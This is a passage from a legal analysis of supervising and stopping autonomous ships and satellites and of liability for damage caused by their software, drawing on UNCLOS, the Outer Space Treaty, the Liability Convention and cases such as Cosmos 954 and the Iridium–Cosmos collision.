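| Rover on Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | About 110 m |

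When a ship's link is working, the signal delay hardly matters. In the example above, the ship travels more than two hundred times as far during the operator's two minutes of thought as it does during the delay. Better screens and fewer ships per operator would therefore help more than a faster satellite link. Once the link fails, however, even a skilled operator ashore cannot help. A ship also needs a considerable distance to stop after it receives an order.

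A person on Earth can drive a slow vehicle on the Moon more or less live, as Soviet crews did with the Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. On Mars, whether controllers can intervene in time depends on how far the rover is from the danger. They could stop it before it reached a cliff 200 metres ahead, but by the time they saw a rock two metres in front of it, the rover would already have hit the rock or driven around it.

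Live override is realistic when an order can reach the machine before it reaches danger and the link is dependable. That is usually true of ships in open water with good connections, many satellites, and slow vehicles on the Moon. On Mars, or anywhere a machine may lose contact for longer than it can safely continue alone, people have to approve its route, its limits and how it will respond to trouble before it sets out.

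The code already combines the two methods for ships, since the master approves the voyage plan beforehand and keeps an override during the voyage. An owner could also make the approval depend on the quality of the link, so that the ship may use a crowded strait only while the connection works and must otherwise stay in open water.

### What "continuing supervision" can mean in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to supervise its private spacecraft continuously but does not specify how. This requirement can hardly mean that an official, or even the operator, must approve each movement. American and Soviet probes had already flown to Venus and Mars by 1967, so the treaty's drafters knew that spacecraft would sometimes act before anyone on Earth could respond.

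Rovers show how supervision can work despite a long signal delay. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, describes how NASA's *Curiosity* and *Perseverance* use cameras and on-board hazard assessment to find their own way across rough ground. People can still choose the destination, decide how steep a slope the rover may attempt and study the results before the next drive. The treaty's rule on supervising private activities does not apply to these government rovers, but a state could supervise a company's rover in the same way. The state would examine the rover's limits before launch and require the company to report each time the rover exceeded them.

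Collision avoidance in Earth orbit presents a different difficulty, which is the number of warnings. A person may have plenty of time to consider any single warning, because signals reach a low satellite in a fraction of a second when it is in contact, and operators often know about a possible collision hours or days ahead. But if each of 6,000 satellites had to dodge something once a month, the operator would make 200 manoeuvres a day, or about one every seven minutes. A person who had to approve them all at that rate might soon approve them without looking, which is another example of the capability gap.

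Large constellations such as Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, increasingly rely on automated systems to assess these risks and avoid collisions, according to Wang. People can still supervise such a system by setting the level of risk at which it acts and checking unusual manoeuvres. They also need to be able to suspend it when it behaves strangely, although a satellite that stops dodging may hit something. When someone takes manual control of a ship, a person is at least steering it, but an operator who took manual control of 6,000 satellites at once could not steer most of them.

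Orbit also has no equivalent of the collision regulations that tell ships which vessel should give way. Two satellites belonging to different companies might both move into each other's path, even if each company supervised its own software carefully, because neither had checked what the other's would do. A regulator can reduce this risk by making operators share their planned manoeuvres, but it can only compel the companies it licenses.

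Country D could borrow much from the shipping code to govern the satellite that was sold to a company there and then steered into the path of a weather satellite. It could require the company to have a named person in charge at all times, put in writing which manoeuvres the software may make alone, keep an independent way to override it, and keep records of its decisions for longer than 30 days. It could also treat a major software update as grounds for retesting the system. These measures would give D's officials something to supervise between granting the licence and receiving the sixth country's complaint.

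## Stopping a machine that no longer obeys

If the container ship in mid-Atlantic has lost its control link and keeps going, someone other than its operator has to stop it, and they need both the right to interfere and the means. The state with that right often has no vessel nearby.

### Boarding a ship that has a flag

On the high seas, the flag state may board its own ship or let another state do so. If the container ship flies Panama's flag and a French frigate is an hour away, Panama can ask France for help. States can also arrange this in advance. Under a 2004 agreement on weapons of mass destruction, the United States may board a suspect Liberian ship if Liberia does not answer its request within two hours. A similar agreement for uncrewed ships that stop responding would be easy to write. Flag states would have little reason to refuse, since few have patrol vessels in mid-ocean.

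Without consent, a foreign warship has to rely on the right of visit in Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It may board if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or certain unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or is hiding that it shares the warship's nationality. A ship's failure to obey its owner is not one of these grounds. Under Article 97, only the flag state may order the ship's detention after a collision, even to investigate.

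The procedure in Article 110 assumes that somebody is aboard. The warship sends a boat under an officer to check the ship's documents, and searches the ship only if suspicion remains. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to produce the documents. The owner could send copies from shore, but if the owner cannot be found, the boarding party would have to start with the search.

The law of piracy is even harder to apply, because the Convention limits piracy to acts by "the crew or the passengers" of a private ship or aircraft. Suppose hackers ashore take over the container ship and threaten to ram a ferry unless the owner pays them. A remote master can reasonably count as crew, but it is hard to argue that the hackers do, and there is nobody on board to arrest. A navy that seized the ship as a pirate vessel might have to compensate Panama if a tribunal ruled that it was not one.

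The navy would also need a legal basis to hack into the ship and cut its engines. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that even non-physical interference can breach the freedom of navigation.

A coastal state has more power over a foreign ship that breaks the state's laws closer to shore. Article 111 allows hot pursuit, so the state can chase the ship onto the high seas and arrest it there. The chase must begin in a zone where the state has the relevant rights and continue without interruption. It must end if the ship enters the territorial sea of its own or a third state. Before the chase begins, the pursuer must give "a visual or auditory signal to stop" from close enough for the ship to see or hear it.

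Flashing a lamp at a ship with nobody aboard achieves nothing unless a camera relays the signal to someone ashore. Radio is more promising, because the arbitrators in the *Arctic Sunrise* case accepted a stop order sent by VHF radio, and a remote operations centre could receive one through the ship's equipment. If the link between the ship and the centre had failed, the order would reach only the ship. A tribunal should probably still accept the order, because otherwise an owner could defeat the pursuit by disconnecting the ship as soon as a patrol boat appeared.

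A state may also have grounds to act when a ship endangers its coast. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain eventually bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. A 1969 convention now lets coastal states take proportionate measures on the high seas after an accident that threatens them with serious oil pollution. It would probably cover an uncrewed tanker drifting towards Cornwall, but it would not cover a container ship steering badly a thousand miles from shore.

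Private salvors might reach a runaway ship before any navy. Under salvage law, those who save a ship in danger are entitled to a reward unless the owner or master has reasonably forbidden the attempt, and a master who has lost contact with the ship is unlikely to object. But a tug can do little while the ship is still moving at 15 knots.

### Whether boarding a stateless ship permits seizing it

Ships without nationality, including those under false flags, have weaker protection from being boarded. On 1 December 2026 Spanish forces on a European Union mission boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman. According to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026), special forces slid down ropes from a helicopter while others approached in small boats, and the crew of 24 did not resist. The mission inspected the ship's papers, confirmed it had no flag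 and let it sail on.

The mission said it had boarded the tanker under Article 110. That article allows a warship to verify a ship's nationality but does not automatically authorise seizure to enforce sanctions (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026). The boarding party's findings might still support further sanctions, or action by officials at the tanker's destination.

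The United States had gone further a year earlier, when it seized the tanker *Skipper* under an American judge's warrant. Guyana denied having registered the ship. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* describes the disagreement over such seizures. Some governments, including the American one, hold that any state may enforce its laws against a ship that no state protects. Others think statelessness only removes the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, so a state still needs some other link to the ship, such as the nationality of its owner or crew, before seizing it. The Convention does not settle the question, and state practice is divided.

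American judges are not unanimous either. Judge Torruella argued in a partial dissent that applying domestic law to a stateless vessel without such a link violated the Convention. His dissent is cited in a judgment in the CML-CMI Database, a collection of shipping cases.

The European Union was less cautious with migrant smugglers' boats than with the *Soufia 1*. Between 2015 and 2020 its Operation Sophia seized and destroyed hundreds of them on the high seas. In *Seizing stateless smuggling vessels on the Mediterranean High Seas*, Coventry finds that the Convention gives no power over stateless vessels beyond boarding and searching them, but argues that the EU's practice has broadened the meaning of "appropriate measures" in a 2000 treaty on migrant smuggling. That broader meaning would not help a navy dealing with a runaway cargo ship, because the treaty concerns only migrant smuggling.

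The broader American view is more persuasive for uncrewed ships. If a state needs a link to the ship, it has almost nothing to base one on when there is no crew and the owner is hidden. One objection to seizure is also weaker. Coventry describes a drug-smuggling case in which the European Court of Human Rights required express legal authority to detain a crew at sea, but an empty ship has no one to detain. States would still need a procedure for returning the ship to an innocent owner.

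A stateless ship may also acquire a flag while a warship is following it. In December 2025 the tanker *Bella 1* became the *Marinera*, with a temporary Russian registration and, according to Just Security, a new coat of paint. American forces boarded it the next month. The Maritime Executive's *What Does UNCLOS Say About the U.S. Boarding of Bella 1* suggests that the United States might invoke hot pursuit and disregard the new flag if the chase began before the ship acquired it. That argument is doubtful if the chase began on the high seas, because Article 111 requires it to begin closer to the pursuing state's shore. An uncrewed ship could change registers just as quickly.

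If a ship has a valid flag but its government refuses to act, the usual remedy is to complain to that government. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) proposes letting other states disregard a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, without treating the registration as invalid, when that state is demonstrably unwilling to control its ships. This is hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* judgment. It is also poorly suited to emergencies, because the paper recommends diplomatic contact and careful collection of evidence first, and the container ship would reach the shipping lane before those steps were complete.

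Seizure also leaves a state with a ship to look after. Schuler (2026) reports in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* that the *Smyrtos* was still anchored off southern England more than five months after British forces seized it, with over 113,000 tonnes of oil aboard. If the tanker had been uncrewed, Britain would have had to put its own people aboard or take over the software. The boarding party would have met no resistance, but it would also have had no crew to slow the ship, lower a ladder or show it how to stop the engines.

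### The glider that China took

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a US Navy underwater glider about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The American survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover the glider, and its crew radioed to ask for it back, without success. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it for the safety of passing ships. The Pentagon said the glider was a vessel with sovereign immunity, meaning no other state had jurisdiction over it. China returned it five days later.

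The American argument depends on what the glider was. It was not a warship, because Article 29 of the Convention requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew. If it was another kind of ship, Article 96 would protect it, because that article gives immunity to ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. If it was not a ship, it was still American property, and the Convention gave China no right to keep it, though a sailor has a better excuse for removing an unknown object from the water than for boarding a ship.

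The incident is a weak precedent because neither government had to prove its case, but it suggests that owners should mark their gliders clearly and tell nearby ships what they are. An uncrewed boat that a navy wants to use for enforcement may not be a warship under Article 29, but Article 110 extends the right of visit to other authorised government ships with clear markings. Inspecting an uncrewed cargo ship would still be awkward, because an uncrewed patrol boat has no officer aboard to send.

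### Acting against the control room instead

Maritime enforcement assumes that people are aboard, so Stępień and Rivera León suggest enforcing the law through people ashore when a ship has no crew. They propose considering whether jurisdiction should go to the state where the remote operations centre is, or where the company that owns the centre is registered. Alternatively, jurisdiction could shift to whichever state is best placed to enforce the law at the time. If South Korea had jurisdiction over the Panamanian ship in the earlier example, it could order the centre in Busan to stop the ship and punish the staff if they refused.

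This would work well with a cooperative government, because an operator can stop the ship without anyone boarding it while it is moving. Korea already has power over people on its territory, so the new rule would mainly confirm that it may use that power to control a foreign ship.

Suppose instead that the centre is in a country that profits from the ship's trade. Other governments can demand the operators' extradition, but a treaty would help only if the host country honoured it. The National Maritime Foundation's *Statelessness and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law* lists a tanker that France detained over a refusal to prove its claimed registration in Benin. A court convicted the captain in absentia in March 2026. A remote master convicted in the same way could go on steering ships from the same desk.

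Giving the host state exclusive jurisdiction would make this worse, because the flag state would lose its own. Stępień and Rivera León also consider giving several states jurisdiction at once, which would let the flag state keep its own but could produce conflicting orders. They expect owners to seek out "autonomous flags of convenience", and owners could choose where to put a control room for the same reasons.

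The proposal does not cover ships with no control room. Stępień and Rivera León assume that every ship will have one, because the technology they describe still needs people at least to supervise it. A ship that complies with IMO's code will also have a human master, but smugglers have no reason to comply. In July 2025 the Colombian navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed semi-submersible with a Starlink antenna, which traffickers had apparently been testing. With a stored route and good navigation software, such a craft might not need the antenna. Stopping it would then mean intercepting it at sea, so states need workable rules for boarding uncrewed craft whatever they decide about control rooms.

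### A neighbour's machine in Antarctica

In Antarctica, the nearest people able to stop a machine may work at another country's station. The law of the high seas still applies to ships there, and the Antarctic Treaty preserves rights under that law. On land, only the operator and its government have an undisputed right to switch off a runaway tractor. A claimant state may think its officials also have this right, but most other governments would disagree. The right of inspection does not include switching machines off, and Annex VI is not yet in force.

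In practice, a station leader who saw a foreign tractor heading for the fuel tanks would surely stop it and explain afterwards. The tractor's owner would probably not complain, since stations depend on one another for rescue and medical help. That goodwill might not last if one country repeatedly disabled another's research equipment on doubtful grounds.

### Why nobody else may move a dead satellite

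States have no right of visit in orbit. A satellite's state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and its owner still owns it. Nothing in the Outer Space Treaty ends these rights when the satellite breaks down, and space has no general law of salvage. A state that wants to tow a foreign wreck therefore needs consent. It should ask the owner and the governments of B and D before towing the satellite that the company in B sold to one in D. It would be wise to ask C as well, because C remains a launching state and might face a claim if the tow went wrong.

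The communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, in April 2010. Its transmitter stayed on as it drifted east along the geostationary belt, where it could pick up and rebroadcast signals meant for other satellites. International radio rules require satellites to be able to switch off their transmissions by remote command, but Galaxy 15 was not accepting commands. Intelsat worked with other operators along the satellite's path to avoid interference. In December the satellite stopped pointing towards the Earth and its batteries ran down. The loss of power reset its electronics, and Intelsat regained control.

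Other operators could plan around Galaxy 15 because it drifted slowly and predictably. A satellite whose software was still choosing manoeuvres would be much harder to avoid. Physical intervention has become more feasible since then. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with another Intelsat satellite to extend its life, and in 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite to a higher orbit. Neither operation went against the owner's wishes. Shooting a satellite down requires less delicate flying than docking with it, but the debris may endanger other satellites.

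Article IX of the treaty requires a state to hold consultations before going ahead with an activity if it has reason to believe the activity could interfere harmfully with what other states are doing in space. A state may also request consultation about another state's planned activity.

This applies more clearly to a state planning a tow than to the owner of a runaway satellite, because a malfunction is not planned. But D's decision to keep using faulty collision-avoidance software might well count as a planned activity. Consultation could give the sixth country orbital data and a contact to call. It would not give that country permission to touch the satellite, and D would not have to agree to anything.

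In an extreme case, a state might plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles, this can excuse a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. For example, the plea would fail if a dead satellite were heading for a crewed space station that could move out of the way.

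A spacecraft approaching another country's satellite to disable it might look like a weapon. Massingham and Stephens suggest that armed forces discuss how to interpret each other's intentions and agree on safe zones for autonomous systems. That seems more achievable than a new treaty, though rival armed forces would have to be willing to talk.

### Withholding what the owner needs

States that cannot reach a machine may still control something its owner needs. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe how law can work by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation instead of using force against them. They find examples from medieval Iceland to modern trade law. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, a state that breaks the rules can lose the right to trade in certain chemicals with the other parties. Hathaway and Shapiro write mainly about states,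 but the same method can work against a shipowner or satellite company.

| What the operator needs | Who can withhold it | How the operator might manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a port | The port state | Transfer cargo at sea or use a friendlier port |
| Insurance | Insurers | Sail uninsured or buy worthless cover |
| Radio spectrum | National regulators | Transmit without a licence |
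| A satellite link or ground station | The company that runs it, or its government | Use another provider, or let the machine run alone |
| A launch | The launch company, or the state that licenses it | Launch from another country |
| Payments | Banks and their governments | Use cash, cryptocurrency or a friendly bank |

Outcasting works only if the target needs something that others can withhold. Hathaway and Shapiro cite Burma, which was already so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011) replies that the pressure really comes from states' dependence on one another, which makes cooperation valuable. On either account, a shipowner with a friendly port, bank and insurer has little to fear from exclusion elsewhere.

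Registries and governments have tried outcasting against the shadow fleet. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho describes how some large registries removed suspect tankers or refused to accept them, which created business for smaller registries. Britain and the EU sanctioned the company that runs Gabon's registry in July 2025, but its operations appeared unchanged some months later. Comoros withdrew its private registry operators' authority and had the government issue all certificates itself. Outcasting would probably work better against an owner who wanted to trade with Europe than against one who only needed to deliver oil elsewhere.

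How to stop a target also depends on whether it needs a service or only permission. A bank can stop a payment by not making it. But Hathaway and Shapiro point out that a port that forbids an unsafe ship to leave may need force to keep it there. If the ship is uncrewed, someone in another country might order it to leave, so officials would do well to immobilise it.

Powerful states are harder to exclude. After a dispute over online gambling, the World Trade Organization allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year, but Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. Antigua depended on American trade and had more to lose. A small country whose fishing boats collided with an American company's uncrewed ship might hesitate for the same reason.

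All these measures put pressure on people. Closing a port may persuade an owner to repair faulty software, but it cannot stop a ship that nobody can command. Withholding supplies stops such a ship only when it runs out of something, and a solar-powered craft may keep going for years. Cutting the satellite link could make matters worse by disconnecting the only person still able to steer. A satellite company, like a hosting company asked to cut off an AI agent, should first find out what the machine will do once it is disconnected.

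Before registering an uncrewed ship, a flag state could require that it be designed to slow down and stop if its control room does not renew permission every few hours. The interval would have to be long enough that a brief satellite outage did not leave the ship drifting in a storm.

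## Claiming compensation when software made the decision

When an autonomous machine causes damage, the victims will want to know who pays and what they have to prove. In space, states are mainly the ones who pay, under the 1972 Liability Convention. At sea, the shipowner usually pays, up to a limit, and there is a separate fund for oil spills.

### Two standards of liability

Article II of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. If a satellite crashes into a Portuguese farmhouse, Portugal has to prove which state launched it and that the crash damaged the house. It makes no difference whether an engineer made a mistake or software chose the wrong moment for re-entry. The launching state can reduce what it owes by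 proving that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, unless its own activity broke international law.

Article III covers damage to another state's spacecraft, or to people and property on board, anywhere except on the Earth's surface. The launching state pays only if the damage was due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, explains that the rules differ because the farmer took no part in spaceflight, whereas two satellite operators have accepted similar risks.

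If several states launched an object together, the victim may claim the full amount from any of them. In the earlier example, where a company in country B bought a satellite and had it launched from C, a victim on the ground could claim the full amount from C, which would then have to recover a share from B. If two satellites collide and a fragment hits a house in a third country, both sets of launching states owe that country compensation regardless of fault. They divide the cost according to how far each was to blame, or equally if nobody can tell.

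The Convention does not cover harm to a launching state's own nationals, or to foreigners who help to operate the spacecraft. In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) points out that the exclusion of nationals matters more as missions become more international, because the victim's state is then more likely to be one of the launching states.

### What counts as damage

The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It does not list financial loss. If the software on a crop-monitoring satellite wrongly reports that a wheat harvest has failed, and a trader loses millions by acting on the report, the trader's government would probably have no claim, because the satellite has injured nobody and damaged no property.

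It is less clear whether the definition covers harm to data. According to Pedrazzi, it was mainly about physical impact and perhaps the contamination that follows, and lawyers still debate whether it extends to harm through radio waves. A satellite that transmitted malicious code and permanently disabled a ship's receiver would at least have ruined a piece of property. If the code only copied the shipowner's customer records, calling that damage to property would be much harder. Writers also disagree about losses that follow from physical damage, such as the subscriptions a satellite company loses after a collision.

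Compensation for damage that qualifies has no upper limit. The launching state must put the victim in the position they would have been in had the damage not occurred.

### How a state makes a claim

Only states and certain international organisations can claim under the Convention, and an organisation must do so through a member state. The farmer would depend on the government of their own country to claim or, failing that, the country where the damage happened or where they permanently live. That government has a year to present the claim, from the date of the damage or from when it identified the launching state, and can revise the amount later. It need not try the launching state's courts first, but it may not pursue the same damage in those courts and under the Convention at the same time.

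If diplomats have not settled the claim within a year of the claimant state giving notice that it has submitted its documents, either side can insist on a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. The commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that; otherwise, they only have to consider it in good faith. When Ireland ratified the Convention, it promised to treat such decisions as binding in disputes with any state that made the same promise. Pedrazzi considers the settlement procedure the Convention's main flaw, partly because it does not guarantee a binding result.

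By late November 2024, according to Li, states had made only one formal claim under the Convention.

### Cosmos 954

Canada's claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that carried a nuclear reactor. In January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's statement of claim, all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so (available from Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981). The Soviet Union had given no warning and took months to answer Canada's questions about the reactor.

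The search and cleanup cost almost C$14 million, and Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) describes the claim as modest. Canada left out what the government would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest.

Because the debris had not hurt anyone or destroyed a building, Canada argued that radioactive fragments had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. The Soviet Union never expressly accepted liability, but in 1981 it paid C$3 million in full settlement. The two governments settled without agreeing on the law, so the payment does not show that Canada's argument was right. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space under which compensation includes the cost of search, recovery and cleanup. They are not binding, but Pedrazzi thinks they are very important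 for interpreting the Convention.

Canada did not have to prove why Cosmos 954 had failed, so its case would have been just as strong if machine-learning software had been steering the satellite.

### The Iridium–Cosmos collision

Whether compensation is owed for damage in orbit depends on why the damage happened. On 10 February 2009, a dead Russian communications satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit and destroyed Iridium 33, a working American one. *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* (Kelso, 2009) calls this the first collision between two satellites in orbit.

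The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* describes how Russia and Iridium blamed each other for the collision. Russia said that its satellite could not manoeuvre, so Iridium should have moved out of the way. It added, correctly, that international law did not oblige it to remove a dead satellite. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. Information from before the crash was contradictory and tracking data for that region was lacking, so neither side could prove fault. The Iridium satellite was also launched on a Russian rocket, which arguably made Russia a launching state of both satellites.

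No state pursued a claim, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*. So nobody has ruled on whether an operator that can move its satellite must do so. A tribunal would need to settle that question first in a case about collision-avoidance software.

In 2009, both sides at least knew which satellites had collided. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) estimates that there are over 1.1 million debris fragments of a centimetre or more, while surveillance networks actively track fewer than 37,000 objects. The article suggests that a claimant should only have to show that its account is more likely than not. That would help a state with some evidence, but not one whose satellite failed after being hit by an object too small to track.

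### Whose fault is it if both satellites move?

Suppose that the company in B never sold its satellite and still runs it with collision-avoidance software from a developer in E. The software was trained on records of earlier near misses. It receives a warning about a possible collision with a weather satellite belonging to the sixth country, F. F's operators receive the same warning and raise their satellite's orbit slightly. The software also raises its satellite's orbit, because in nearly all the training records the other satellite stayed in its orbit. The two satellites collide.

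F can claim from B under Article III if it can prove fault, and several parties might be at fault. The developer could have included more cases in which both satellites moved. The company could have tested for such cases, or told F what its satellite was about to do. B's regulator could have refused a licence until the company did both. F's operators didn't share their plans either, which might reduce what F can claim.

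B answers for only some of these mistakes. Chatzipanagiotis connects the phrase "persons for whom it is responsible" to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, so B answers for its own company as well as its regulator. The developer is in E and is not B's national, so its poor choice of training data would probably matter only if B's company should have noticed it.

F also has to say what a careful operator would have done. Dennerley notes in *State liability for space object collisions* that the Convention requires fault without defining it or setting a standard of care. Chatzipanagiotis takes fault to mean failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the damage. For AI, that failure could involve poor training data, inadequate testing, missed updates, unclear warnings to users, or no way for a person to intervene. In *Space Liability* (Bratu, Makapela and colleagues), Gabriele Redigonda suggests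 measuring a state's care against non-binding rules such as the UN's 2019 guidelines on the sustainability of space activities. These guidelines encourage operators to assess collision risks throughout a flight and to share contact details. If B's company had done neither, F would have a reasonable case.

Chatzipanagiotis also proposes a minimum standard, under which there would be fault if a reasonable person flying a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided the damage. This is of limited help to F, because F's own human operators chose the same manoeuvre. F would have to argue that a careful person would have contacted the other operator first.

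### Can a machine's decision be a person's fault?

In *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty* (2018), Long doubts that Article III would work in such a case. Article III requires the fault of a state or a person, and software is neither. If the satellite chose its manoeuvre without human approval, perhaps the only way to prevent the collision was not to install the software. Long thinks treating the installation as fault would hold back useful technology. It would also be hard to show that the damage was a foreseeable result of anything a person did.

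On the first part of this, Chatzipanagiotis argues persuasively that F does not need to show the software was at fault, because inadequate testing or supervision is a human failure. The company decided how much to test, and the regulator decided whether that was enough.

Foreseeability is more difficult, and here Chatzipanagiotis largely agrees with Long. A system that keeps learning may do things its operator could not have predicted, which breaks the causal link between the operator's mistake and the damage. But this objection seems too strong for F's case. F should not have to prove that anyone foresaw the exact manoeuvre that night, since any engineer could foresee that the other satellite might move too.

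Sometimes no human will be at fault. The company might have tested the software thoroughly and shared its plans, but a rare combination of sensor readings could still produce a bad manoeuvre. F would then bear its own loss, as it would if a thruster valve had failed in a way that no inspection could have revealed. Fault liability normally works this way, so AI creates no special gap here.

The practical obstacle for F is getting evidence. The company has the software's records and test results, and the Convention contains no procedure for making B hand them over. B could settle many such disputes sooner by requiring its operators to preserve these records and give them to investigators.

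Long's alternative is to claim under Article VI, on the ground that B failed to make sure its company complied with the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI is not limited to launching states, and Long argues that reparation under it can include financial harm that the Liability Convention leaves out. But F would still have to identify a rule that B or its company had broken. The obvious candidate is the duty in Article IX to act with due regard to other states' interests, and applying it would again require deciding what a careful operator would have done. F would also lose the right to insist on a Claims Commission.

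Long considers a third possibility, that a state of registry breaches Article VIII if it loses control of an intelligent satellite, but rejects it because states could stop registering such satellites. States that are party to the Registration Convention would breach it by doing so.

F has more reason to rely on Article VI if the company in B sold its satellite to one in D before the collision. In that case, D's company made the mistakes, but D is not a launching state and owes nothing under the Liability Convention. B and C are launching states, but they pay only for their own fault or the fault of people they are responsible for. F could argue that B is still responsible because the satellite remains on its register, or that B was careless in allowing the sale. If neither argument succeeded, F's best claim would be against D under Article VI.

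### Li's proposal to change the Convention

Li would amend the Convention instead. States that procure or control the AI running a spacecraft would count as launching states, and so would private companies. This would cover the sale to D, since D's company controls the software, but it would make the term "launching state" rather misleading.

For collisions in space, Li wants agreed standards of care that depend on how autonomous the system is, with stricter safety requirements where people have less control. F could then compare the company's tests with a published standard, and the company would know in advance what it had to do. Chatzipanagiotis also wants international safety standards but would start with non-binding rules, doubting that states would agree to amend the treaties.

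Li's third proposal is harder to defend. It would make a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground only if nobody had properly certified the AI on board. If the state had certified it with due care, the victim would have to prove a breach of the standards of care. Li argues that it may be unfair to make a state pay for decisions it did not control, and that information about spacecraft is now much easier to find.

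However, the state decided whether to allow the launch, while the farmer in Portugal had no control over it. Public information about launches and accidents is also a poor substitute for the software's training data and internal records. Li accepts that absolute liability should remain as it is until certification standards are widely accepted. Even then, it is unclear why the farmer should lose an automatic right to compensation because a foreign government had approved the software.

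Extending absolute liability to collisions in space would not work well either. B and F would each owe the other for a destroyed satellite, whoever had made the mistake. Chatzipanagiotis expects insurance to fill much of the gap, especially policies that satellite owners take out on their own property.

A state that pays under the Convention may pass the cost on to the company. Under a bill that Estonia's cabinet backed on 26 November 2026, a satellite operator might have to repay everything the state had paid in international compensation, even if the operator was not at fault. It could not avoid repayment by blaming its software. According to Teige's *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (2026), operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident and could owe the rest themselves. Makapela, in the same collection as Redigonda, warns that insurance requirements can keep newcomers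 from developing countries out of space.

### Collisions at sea

Fault also decides who pays when ships collide, but the shipowner is liable, not the flag state. Under a 1910 convention, each owner is liable in proportion to their ship's fault, or equally if the proportions cannot be established. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

This works better than Article III of the Liability Convention because the standard of care is much clearer. Ships have the collision regulations, and courts have more than a century of decisions on what careful seamanship requires. If the uncrewed container ship from the earlier sections failed to give way to a fishing boat, the boat's owner could point to the rule the ship broke without first explaining how the ship's software worked. The 1910 convention abolished legal presumptions of fault, so a court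 might still have to decide whether a software error counts as the ship's fault when nobody ashore was careless.

Shipowners can usually limit what they pay. In countries that apply the current international limits, the owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons can limit claims for property damage from one accident to about 45.6 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the unit that Annex VI uses for Antarctica. A separate limit of about 91.2 million SDR applies to deaths and injuries. These sums would easily cover the loss of a fishing boat and its crew, but perhaps not the loss of a cruise ship.

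As under Annex VI, owners lose this protection if they personally caused the loss on purpose or through conscious recklessness. An owner who merely bought unreliable software would keep the limit, but one who sent a ship through a fishing fleet knowing that its system could not detect small boats might lose it.

### Oil pollution

After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, states set up a more generous compensation system for oil spills from tankers. The shipowner is strictly liable, so a coastal state need not prove that anyone was careless. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the owner and insurer cannot pay enough, an international fund provides additional compensation. A supplementary fund provides a further amount for states that have joined it.

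| Source of money | Who provides it | Total available for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability | The owner and its insurer | From 4.51 million SDR for a small tanker to 89.77 million SDR for the largest |
| 1992 Fund | Companies and other bodies in member states that receive large amounts of oil by sea | 203 million SDR, including the owner's share |
| Supplementary Fund | The same kinds of oil receivers, in states that have joined it | 750 million SDR, including the other two layers |

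Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute to the 1992 Fund. The system covers cleanup, damaged property and reasonable measures to restore the environment. It can also compensate fishermen and hotel owners for income lost because of a spill, even if the oil never touches their property, whereas a trader who loses money because of misleading data from a crop-monitoring satellite has no such right.

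A software error would not excuse an uncrewed tanker's owner from liability for a spill. A cyberattack might, because the owner is exempt if someone else intentionally caused the whole spill. The 1992 Fund would then pay, unless the attack was an act of war. The fund can also pay when nobody knows which tanker spilled the oil, if the claimant proves that the oil came from a tanker.

The fund exists for cases like the *Caroline Bezengi*, whose owner had dissolved and for which no insurer came forward. But the fund's limit is 203 million SDR, somewhat under $300 million, and the higher estimates for the cleanup off Oman reach $500 million.

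### What each system needs

Each system depends on someone who can pay, damage that people can measure and some knowledge of where it came from.

| System | Who can pay | Damage that is easiest to measure | What the victim must know about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability Convention, damage on the ground | A launching state | Injuries, destroyed property | Which object caused it and who launched it |
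| Liability Convention, damage in space | A launching state | The value of a satellite | The same, and whose fault it was |
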